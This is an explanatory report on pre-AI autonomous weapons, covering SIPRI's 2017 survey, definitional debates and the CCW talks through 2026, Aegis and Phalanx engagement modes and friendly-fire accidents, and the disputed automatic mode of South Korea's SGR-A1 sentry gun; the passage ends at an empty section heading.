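# Weapons that could engage targets on their own before modern AI: Aegis, Phalanx, Harpy, the SGR-A1 and SIPRI's 2017 survey

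## What makes a weapon autonomous, and what did SIPRI's 2017 survey find?

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Definitions differ on borderline cases, and armed forces have for decades used weapons that fit some of them. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on US warships, can fire on an incoming missile without an order for that shot. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area until it detects a working radar, then destroys itself by diving into it. Neither weapon was developed from the machine learning behind today's AI systems.

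Since 2013 governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. To inform these discussions, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armaments and arms control, spent a year mapping what already existed. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reported the results in November 2017, as a new group of government experts opened its first meeting in Geneva.

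### Sensing, deciding and acting

Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. Any physical system that does this can sense, decide and act. Sensing takes both sensors to collect data and software to interpret them. A control program then picks a course of action, and the machine carries it out by moving, steering or firing. None of this requires much intelligence. Their example of the simplest kind of decision is a landmine, which follows a single rule to detonate if the weight on it lies between two set values. More elaborate machines keep a model of their surroundings, as a robot vacuum cleaner keeps a map of the floor, and the most elaborate choose among possible actions by how well they serve a goal.

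Many weapons find targets with automatic target recognition (ATR), software that dates from the 1970s and in 2017 still relied on its original principle. Before the mission, people load a library of signatures, each describing how a type of target appears to the sensor. The software then checks whether incoming data match an entry in the library. The criteria are simple: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, sound for a submarine. If several objects match, the software ranks them by rules that people also set beforehand.

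Automatic target recognition (ATR) was limited in 2017. It could not learn new target signatures after launch, and most systems recognised only large, distinctive military objects. Sentry guns were the only weapons that used it to detect people, and they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Bad weather or a cluttered background sharply raised the rate of false detections. The software also could not judge whether civilians were close to the target, which an attacker must do to comply with the law of armed conflict. SIPRI's survey attributed the slow progress to a lack of training and testing data, partly because militaries classified so much of it, and to machine learning being too unpredictable to use outside the laboratory.

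The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch sorts weapons by the role of the human, which is separate from how well the machine recognises targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input. These are often settings on one machine. Air defence systems typically offer both in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes, so the same launcher may need approval for each shot in one mode but not in the other.

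### Three definitions and two weapons

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human ...". The Phalanx meets this definition in its automatic mode, in which it fires if an object is closing in, would hit the ship on its present path and is flying within set speed limits. The crew can stop the gun, but it can fire without their input. The Harpy meets the definition more clearly, since nobody operates it after launch.

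The International Committee of the Red Cross reaches the same answer by looking at what it calls the "critical functions". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select targets (search for, detect, identify or track them) and attack them (intercept, use force against, neutralise, damage or destroy them) without human intervention. Including "intercept" extends the definition to weapons that mainly shoot down other weapons, such as the Phalanx.

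British military doctrine of August 2017 counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level" intent and direction, and choose among alternative courses of action to bring about a desired state. The Phalanx and the Harpy both fall well short of this definition. The Phalanx applies thresholds of speed and trajectory, and the Harpy looks for radar signals and follows rules that people wrote before launch. No weapon that relies on matching signatures to a library would qualify, so a government using this definition could field such weapons and still truthfully say it had no autonomous ones.

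Only the Human Rights Watch scheme distinguishes the Harpy from a supervised Phalanx. A ban on weapons with the human out of the loop would cover the Harpy but not the supervised Phalanx. A ban using the American or Red Cross definition would cover both, and a ban using the British definition would cover neither.

### What SIPRI counted

Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded systems' functions instead of using the labels. Their dataset lists military systems with some autonomy in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other machines or with troops) and health management (handling the system's own power supply and faults). It covers systems that were in service or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries. They used open sources, including industry guides, newspapers, company websites, interviews and YouTube videos. They aimed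 for at least three independent sources per system, found this difficult for many, and used a colour code to grade the reliability of their information.

As of April 2017, SIPRI's dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. It counts models rather than individual weapons and was never meant to be exhaustive. Of the 381 systems, 131 were still under development.

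Mobility was the commonest use of autonomy, in 277 systems. Targeting came second with 154, which divide as follows.

| Role of autonomy in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can engage targets without direct human involvement | 49 |
| ATR as a decision aid; a human decides whether to attack | 50 |
| ATR as a decision aid; unclear whether the system can also engage by itself | 31 |
| Not known to be armed (23 unarmed, 1 unclear) | 24 |

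The figure of 49 is the one people are most likely to repeat, but it is less certain than it looks. According to a footnote to the figure, open sources did not reveal whether the recognition software was linked to automated fire control. That remark probably belongs with the 31 unclear systems, which it fits much better, but if it does apply to the 49, some of them are guesses. The figure is also not a count of weapons in service. SIPRI identified 17 models of active protection system, which defend armoured vehicles by shooting at incoming rockets and missiles. All 17 were designed to fire automatically, but armed forces were using only seven.

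Most of the weapons that could attack by themselves were defensive. At least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and 63 of those had deployed more than one type. American engineers built the first such system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The shot is automated because a person can't approve it fast enough. An active protection system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can handle a launch from 10 metres.

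The summary of SIPRI's 2017 survey says that these defensive weapons operate under human supervision and fire autonomously only when people would be too slow. That fairly describes the intended use of ship and base defences, but "supervision" is too strong a word for active protection systems. A vehicle's crew can switch the system off but cannot veto a particular shot, and Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledge elsewhere in the report that there is too little time to supervise the engagement.

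### Were loitering weapons the only offensive type?

The survey also found that loitering weapons, such as the Harpy, were the only "offensive" type known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously. People decide beforehand where such a weapon may search, for how long, and for what category of target.

The finding depends on the survey's exclusion of guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, which Boulanin and Verbruggen left out mainly because mapping them would have been a study in itself. They did discuss a few, including the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, which does much the same job as an autonomous loitering weapon, a comparison they make themselves. Its operators can assign it an area instead of a particular vehicle. The missile then searches that area by radar for armoured vehicles, reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings, and attacks targets that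 match. It has no human-in-the-loop mode after launch, although an operator can choose to guide it with a laser. Because it is built to destroy tanks, it is offensive in the ordinary sense. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that the Tomahawk anti-ship missile worked in a similar way in the 1980s.

There are reasons to separate guided munitions from loitering weapons such as the Harpy. Most guided munitions home in on a target that a person has already picked, and Brimstone is an exception. A newer version of the Harpy can also stay in the air for nine hours, long enough for the situation below to change completely, whereas a missile searches only briefly on its way to impact. Still, this difference in search time is one of degree. SIPRI's finding holds only for the systems it counted.

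### Autonomy in weapons, or autonomous weapons?

The report closes with eight recommendations to the diplomats in Geneva. Boulanin and Verbruggen first urge states to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" rather than autonomous weapons in general, and then ask them to look less at "full" autonomy and more at how autonomy changes human control. Their reasoning follows from how they built the dataset. Self-steering raises few legal or ethical worries and autonomous target selection raises many, so a single label for the whole weapon hides the difference. The human's role can also change during a mission. In a statement at the launch, SIPRI added that a debate about fully autonomous systems did not reflect how militaries saw the future. Boulanin expected autonomy to transform how people use weapons but never to replace people completely.

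The other recommendations widen the subject further to include swarms and intelligence processing, and call for case studies. The survey suggests one on loitering weapons, in which states could vary the area, the loitering time and the degree of human control, and ask at what point using the weapon becomes unacceptable.

The confusion over how to classify the Phalanx and the Harpy supports this approach. If the US government calls a gun autonomous and the British government does not, they are unlikely to settle an argument about the category, and a rule against "fully autonomous" weapons could cover almost nothing that anyone owns. But a treaty has to specify what it bans, and autonomy in general is too broad for that. This was a problem for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and the 19 states that wanted a pre-emptive ban in 2017. Such a broad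 subject also suits governments that would rather prolong the talks.

The Red Cross definition starts from functions, as SIPRI wanted, but by naming two of them it also defines a category of weapons. The choice between the two approaches is therefore less stark than SIPRI made it sound. The states in Geneva eventually took roughly the same approach as the Red Cross.

### The talks after November 2026

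In 2023 the parties to the CCW told their expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying what kind of instrument. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

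The treaty's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a clear majority of the treaty's 128 parties in favour of such an instrument. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

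*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from the side of those who want a treaty, describes how the text was weakened in the last hours. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week. It is still undecided whether the eventual instrument will be binding.

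The latest agreed wording on lethal autonomous weapons makes no exception for older designs. It appears in paragraph 25 of the September report, which the lawyer Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes weapons and other technology that work together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with deadly effect and without an operator intervening. The Harpy, which is already in service, appears to fit, since nobody intervenes after launch and a warhead that strikes a crewed radar can kill.

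The Phalanx is harder to classify. It mostly shoots at missiles, which have nobody aboard, but it can also engage fast attack boats, which have crews. The test is what a system can do, not how a navy normally uses it, so the wording, read literally, covers the Phalanx too. The expert group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), was more explicit. Under that draft, a system could still fit the description if a human had set the target parameters, as with the Harpy, or if it could be used without loss of life, as the Phalanx usually is. The September wording makes loss of life part of the description, and a government that wanted its ship defences left out could base an argument on that. It could also point out that the group's mandate concerns "emerging technologies", while navies have had the Phalanx for decades.

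Sari worries that the wording may also be too broad in another way. Because the components need only operate together and be capable of contributing, a sensor that sometimes feeds data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of one. The wording could then cover some of the 24 systems in SIPRI's table that recognise targets but are not known to carry weapons.

An instrument could cover a weapon without prohibiting it. The September wording describes the scope of an instrument, but states have yet to agree on what it would forbid. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen expected most governments and civil society experts to find most of the existing systems unproblematic as their owners then used them.

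## How do Aegis and Phalanx decide what to shoot, and what has gone wrong?

Navies let some ship defences fire automatically because an anti-ship missile leaves a crew so little time. A rough figure follows from the curvature of the Earth. These missiles often fly a few metres above the sea, and a ship's radar cannot detect one until it comes over the horizon, at a distance of about

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

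Here d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor of 4.12 accounts for the atmosphere bending radar waves slightly downwards. With a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, d is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 700 metres per second takes 39 seconds.

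The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. If the ship's own missile averages 900 metres per second and the captain wants to hit the attacker 10 km out, to leave time for a second attempt, the missile needs 11 seconds to get there. That leaves about 48 seconds to detect, identify and decide in the slower case, and 14 in the faster one. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave CBS's *60 Minutes* a similar figure in February 2024, saying crews in the Red Sea had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot.

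Aircraft at ordinary heights are a different matter. The same radar could in principle see one at 4,000 metres from almost 280 km away.

### How Phalanx opens fire

Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a 20-millimetre gun with its own search and tracking radars on a single mount. In automatic mode, the computer works out the course and speed of each object that the search radar detects. It treats an object as a target if the object is approaching, would hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within the set limits.

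The gun then fires up to 75 rounds a second at a range of roughly 1.5 km. Its radar tracks the target and the bullets, and the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it. From that range, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would reach the ship in five seconds, and one flying at 700 would reach it in about two.

None of the three tests checks whether an object is friendly. Close-in systems seldom carry identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could therefore pass all three tests. To protect it, people must keep it out of the gun's range or take the gun out of automatic mode.

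### How Aegis gets from a track to a launch

Aegis works on a larger scale, connecting the radars, computers and weapons of a whole cruiser or destroyer. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists the close-in gun among those weapons, along with longer-range missiles such as the SM-2. When the radar detects something, Aegis opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and height. The system and its operators then identify the track from its IFF replies, its behaviour, and reports from other ships and aircraft over the Link 16 data link.

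Aegis also compares each track with doctrine statements, rules that the crew has entered in advance. A hypothetical rule might be to treat an unidentified track as a hostile cruise missile and engage it if it approaches from a certain direction, below a certain height and above a certain speed. Aegis then chooses a weapon and calculates when to launch.

Whether Aegis launches a missile depends on its mode. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018).

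| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Direct the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also prepares a firing solution | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the remaining steps | Take a positive action before launch |
| Auto-Special | Launches at any track that fits the active doctrine | Nothing, but can intervene |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. The ship's captain is responsible for which doctrine statements are active, and the crew can turn a key that physically prevents any launch. Under American procedure, an order to stop engaging lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to destroy those missiles.

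So Aegis can fire without approval, but that is weak evidence of how often crews let it. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that the system "theoretically could operate fully autonomously", but that crews choose how far to trust it. He expected them to rely on automation more and more, with operators exercising "command by negation", in which the system proceeds unless a person objects. Newer software shows operators probabilities and the reasons for its choices. Calabrese's company sells this automation, but his point about time agrees with the arithmetic above.

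### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot deaths

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. He ordered two missiles fired at it about seven minutes after it took off.

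The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were correct. It attributed the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. But the display made the mistake easier, because it gave height as a number on a small panel, and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An expert interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025) drew the lesson that what appears on the screen "can sometimes be deceptive", which slightly overstates the display's part in the error. The fault was mainly human, and Aegis did not fire on its own.

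Automation played a larger part in the deaths that the US Army's Patriot air defence system caused in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were much too broad for the threat from Iraq, that the battery lacked some identification codes, and that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The operators had followed their procedures, so the blame lies mostly with the classification rules and the missing safeguards.

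On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. The accident combined a system error, the false track, with an operator's failure to anticipate that the order would let the battery fire.

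In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of its crews to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight. The board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units. This gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could kill someone.

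### When Phalanx hit the wrong thing

The known Phalanx accidents are smaller, and most happened in exercises. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the known facts, except for the Yūgiri, where investigators blamed the officer.

| Date | What happened | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | USS Antrim's gun hit a target drone. Wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship and killed a civilian instructor. | Procedure: the drone flew too close to the ship |
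| October 1989 | USS El Paso's gun hit a drone and fired again as it fell. Rounds struck USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. | Machine and procedure: the falling drone still counted as a target, with a ship beyond it |
| February 1991 | USS Jarrett's gun, in automatic mode, fired at radar decoys from USS Missouri. Four rounds hit the battleship but killed nobody. | Machine and procedure: the gun could not recognise decoys, and a friendly ship was in its line of fire |
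| June 1996 | The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target. Both crew survived. | Operator: an officer gave the order to fire too early |

In three of the four cases, the gun did roughly what its designers intended. It fired at objects that met its criteria, but people had not made sure that everything in range was a suitable target with nothing behind it.

A ship's defences can also fail to stop an incoming threat. DOT&E reported that a target drone simulating an anti-ship missile struck the Aegis cruiser USS Chancellorsville during a test. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The crew of the Vincennes knew about the Stark when they had to decide whether to fire on the Airbus.

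### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members had ejected moments before. The second missed by one or two plane lengths. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

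The crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area. The strike group had been fighting off Houthi drones and missiles that night, and the attack had come earlier than expected. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay on the naval history site Station HYPO, explains that ships under such an attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly", and that IFF was usually the last check before firing. If IFF failed, a friendly aircraft could therefore be treated as a target.

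USS Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The Link 16 data link had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The people on watch did not know IFF was faulty. They believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they labelled the jets "unknown".

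Investigators still held the captain responsible. They judged the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*) and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The U.S. Navy's summary stresses a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

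The Navy's spending suggests that technical faults deserve more of the blame than this summary implies. One officer told The War Zone that the IFF software fault existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, and another told it that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Machine, operator and procedure all failed on the Gettysburg, but the findings describe a captain's decision to shoot, so Aegis was apparently not firing in Auto-Special.

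Human supervision also failed after the launch. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Both missiles had been launched within about one minute, but Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing events, gave no order to break off for almost five minutes.

### What the successful engagements reveal

Despite these accidents, the systems have a long record of successful defence. Between October 2023 and the shootdown, the Houthis tried to attack US naval forces more than 200 times. In the first month, the destroyer USS Carney shot down cruise missiles and drones over several hours. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely reportedly used its Phalanx against a cruise missile that came within about a mile after the outer defences had failed to stop it. That April, American destroyers intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel.

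The Truman's group then spent weeks under missile and drone attack during Operation Rough Rider, the American air campaign of spring 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The losses in that deployment came from the ships' own mishaps.

Public accounts of these engagements rarely specify whether the weapons were in automatic mode. Cooper's remark about crews deciding in seconds suggests that people approved at least some of the long-range shots. Automatic fire seems likely in the Gravely's case because the distance was so short, but that is an inference. The record therefore shows that the weapons work, but not how much of their success came from letting them fire on their own.

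### Is a person who can press stop in control?

American policy treats human supervision as a reason for lighter scrutiny of some weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts "operator-supervised" weapons used against "materiel targets" in local defence, provided they are protecting crewed platforms or occupied installations from attacks that are "time-critical" or numerous enough to overwhelm the defence. Permitted targets can include crewed aircraft, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel.

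The exemption removes only the senior review. Testing and legal review still apply, as does the general requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can meet this requirement without being in the loop, by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

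*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, reported that the 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged. The revision did widen the exemption to cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The version on the Pentagon's directives website is dated January 2023, and it is unclear from public sources whether the department met the September deadline.

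The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the exemption is meant for attacks that may be too fast for an operator to do this. With Phalanx, an operator may have five seconds or less to intervene. The crew therefore has to do most of the useful supervision earlier, when it sets the limits, selects the mode and keeps friendly aircraft clear.

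Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including the Vincennes and the Patriot cases, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They argue that decades of automation have reduced operators to monitoring machines that they often do not understand well enough to question, without a full picture of the situation or the time to form one. They say that armed forces made so little control seem normal by using the weapons, though no government openly decided it was acceptable, and that states then exempted air defence from the debate about autonomous weapons as though it raised no problem.

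Defenders of these systems reply that no human could react in time. This is plainly right for a fast missile a few kilometres away, and the attack on the Stark shows how dangerous it can be to leave a gun on standby. Requiring approval for each shot would often leave a ship with no defence. The targets are also usually missiles and drones with nobody aboard, so a mistaken shot normally just wastes ammunition.

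The argument that crews have only seconds to react fits the worst accidents much less well. The Vincennes had several minutes. The jets that the Gettysburg fired on were returning from a mission the strike group had planned, and the crew could have tracked them long before they came near. Both crews were short of time partly because they had already misidentified the aircraft. The need to react within seconds justifies automating the last shot at a missile, but it is a poor excuse for identifying aircraft poorly earlier on.

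Bode and Watts's evidence is also limited. The crew of the Vincennes misjudged the Airbus despite correct data from Aegis, so requiring another human approval would not obviously have saved it. Their case is stronger on whether operators understand the system than on who authorizes firing. The Patriot crew that readied its launchers in April 2003, for example, had authority over the system but did not intend to fire. Their claim about norms is harder to test, though Directive 3000.09 gives it some support by making this use of autonomy a routine exception.

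Congress has been considering more specific duties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version was less detailed, and the Arms Control Association described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain.

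A stop control alone would have done little to help the Gettysburg, where it was possible to order a cease-fire but the order came too late. The draft's plan for a central record of failures and near misses might do more, because the ship's IFF had been breaking down for weeks and the people on watch that night did not know about it.

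## Could South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun fire on its own?

South Korea built the SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount, to guard against people, whereas Aegis and Phalanx mostly shoot at machines. Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence company, finished developing the gun in 2006. The government wanted it for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide that has separated the two Koreas since the 1953 armistice. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that the commerce minister who unveiled the gun thought it could replace soldiers in front-line units.

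The SGR-A1 monitors its surroundings with low-light cameras and with heat and motion detectors. Its software uses pattern recognition to tell people from animals and other objects (Kumagai, *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, 2007). The Commerce Ministry said the gun could distinguish a person from a vehicle 1.2 miles (1.9 km) away by day and at half that distance by night. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives longer detection ranges of two miles and one mile.

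When the system detects someone, it can issue a spoken warning. The journalist Gibson (2010) also mentions equipment for exchanging army codes, presumably so that South Korean patrols could identify themselves. The software can reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, and Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of a test in which a soldier playing an enemy surrendered to the gun. The system can also sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its machine gun, which has a range of about 800 metres.

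### Why people are harder to identify than missiles

Phalanx can rely on speed and trajectory because few things other than weapons fly fast and low on a course that will hit a ship. A person's heat and movement show only that somebody is there. A farmer, a defector and a commando walking through the same scrub at night look much alike on a thermal camera. The camera can't show whether they belong to an armed force, are taking part in fighting or are trying to surrender, which are the facts that matter in law.

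The Super aEgis II, a later South Korean sentry gun, can detect a little more. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and its maker was working on software to recognise uniforms. But a soldier who comes to defect may wear the same uniform as one who comes to attack. Raised arms are a better sign of surrender, though a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border at Panmunjom under fire from his fellow soldiers and collapsed with serious wounds on the southern side. The law of armed conflict protects people incapacitated by wounds as well as those who surrender.

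Samsung's engineers avoided most of this problem by relying on location. Velez-Green writes that they programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any person in the DMZ as an enemy.

### Was there an automatic mode?

Accounts differ on who fires the gun. Samsung's 2010 denial that it could fire on its own appeared in the newspaper Stars and Stripes, and Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* summarised that report.

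| Date | Source | Who fires? |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Samsung's publicity, according to Gibson | The gun can act autonomously |
| 2007 | The head of Samsung's team, quoted by Velez-Green | A human "should" make the final decision |
| 2007 | Samsung, in Popular Science | A person must engage a key before pressing the fire button |
| 2008 | A university study for the US Navy | A soldier, or the gun itself in automatic mode |
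| 2010 | A Samsung spokesman, relayed by Computerworld | A person; the gun cannot fire automatically |
| 2012 | Human Rights Watch | The gun, if a human gives the command |
| 2015 | Velez-Green | The gun can reportedly fire by itself under supervision, but this is uncertain |
| 2017 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, main text | An operator, whom the gun alerts |
| 2017 | Boulanin and Verbruggen, appendix | The gun is listed under "autonomous engagement" |

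The evidence for an automatic mode is weaker than the number of reports suggests. The study for the US Navy mentions the mode without citing a source. Velez-Green also cites reports by The Atlantic, the BBC, NBC and others, but news reports on such subjects often repeat one another. He argues that if a human "should" decide, the gun must be able to decide without one, but an engineer could easily say "should" about a gun that had no automatic mode.

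There are reasons to doubt Samsung's denials too. Velez-Green points out that after bad press about killer robots on the border, neither the company nor the government could easily have admitted to an automatic mode. Gibson accused South Korea of a "rhetorical U-turn" over whether it would deploy fully autonomous guns. A motive to hide an automatic mode makes the denials less informative, but it isn't evidence that the gun had one.

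SIPRI's report gives conflicting answers. The text says that the SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech reportedly can only alert an operator, who then takes control, but the appendix lists both guns under "autonomous engagement". SIPRI put a star beside entries with conflicting information, but neither gun has one. The most likely explanation is that the appendix used one heading for every sentry gun, whether or not the heading fitted.

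The text deserves more weight because it is more specific, but it adds little independent support to what Samsung said. It cites a Jane's article about the Israeli gun for the claim that an operator takes over. It cites the same Stars and Stripes article that carried Samsung's denial for the SGR-A1's crew of one operator and one commander.

The SGR-A1 probably needed a person to fire it when the army tested it in 2010. In accounts from that year, the gun sets off an alarm in a command centre, an operator speaks to the intruder through it, and commanders decide whether to shoot. It is unclear whether Samsung had earlier built an automatic mode. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank, still describes the SGR-A1 as having a human on the loop, which goes beyond the evidence.

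An automatic mode would not have been hard to add, because a remotely fired gun that already finds and follows people lacks only a link between detection and firing. If that link is software, an outsider can't see whether it exists. A key that physically broke the firing circuit would be a stronger safeguard, but Samsung's brief description doesn't make clear whether its key did this.

### Did the army put it in the zone?

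SIPRI's report says South Korea never fielded sentry guns in the DMZ because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. It adds that the army used the SGR-A1 experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that the gun had been retired by 2017.

News reports from July 2010 give a different account. Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) quoted a defence ministry spokesman, who said the military "has been testing such robots along the border". It also cited a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap that the army had installed a 400 million won (about $330,000) unit the month before at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) placed the post on the southern side of the zone and said the army would put guns at posts along the whole DMZ if the trial succeeded.

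SIPRI's claim that the gun was never deployed in the DMZ is hard to accept given this evidence. It infers what happened from what the armistice allowed, yet both Koreas have long kept armed guard posts inside the zone. One of SIPRI's two sources for the gun's use abroad is the Stars and Stripes article, headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a gun on the southern edge is "along" the DMZ but arguably not in it.

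South Korea may also have run an earlier trial. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reported that the country tested electronic sensors and armed robots for a year, until autumn 2007, and then halted plans to replace human guards along parts of the DMZ. According to the report, the sensors had failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. If the report is right, the equipment could not reliably detect people, a more basic problem than telling soldiers from civilians.

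There is good evidence that the SGR-A1 was tested in or beside the DMZ in 2010, but weaker evidence that armed units were permanently deployed there. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational. Samsung Techwin told the trade publication SecurityInformed that its SGR devices had been "successfully deployed" along the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone. But the weapon was optional on the SGR-1, the version the company was selling, so some of those devices may have been unarmed cameras.

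A later South Korean project focused on surveillance. Janes (2021) described a robot that runs along a rail at 5 metres per second and can detect unusual movement more than 1 km away by day and 200 metres at night. It then alerts a control centre or sounds a warning. The country's arms procurement agency expected it to enter service if it met the military's requirements.

### Buyers who wanted an operator

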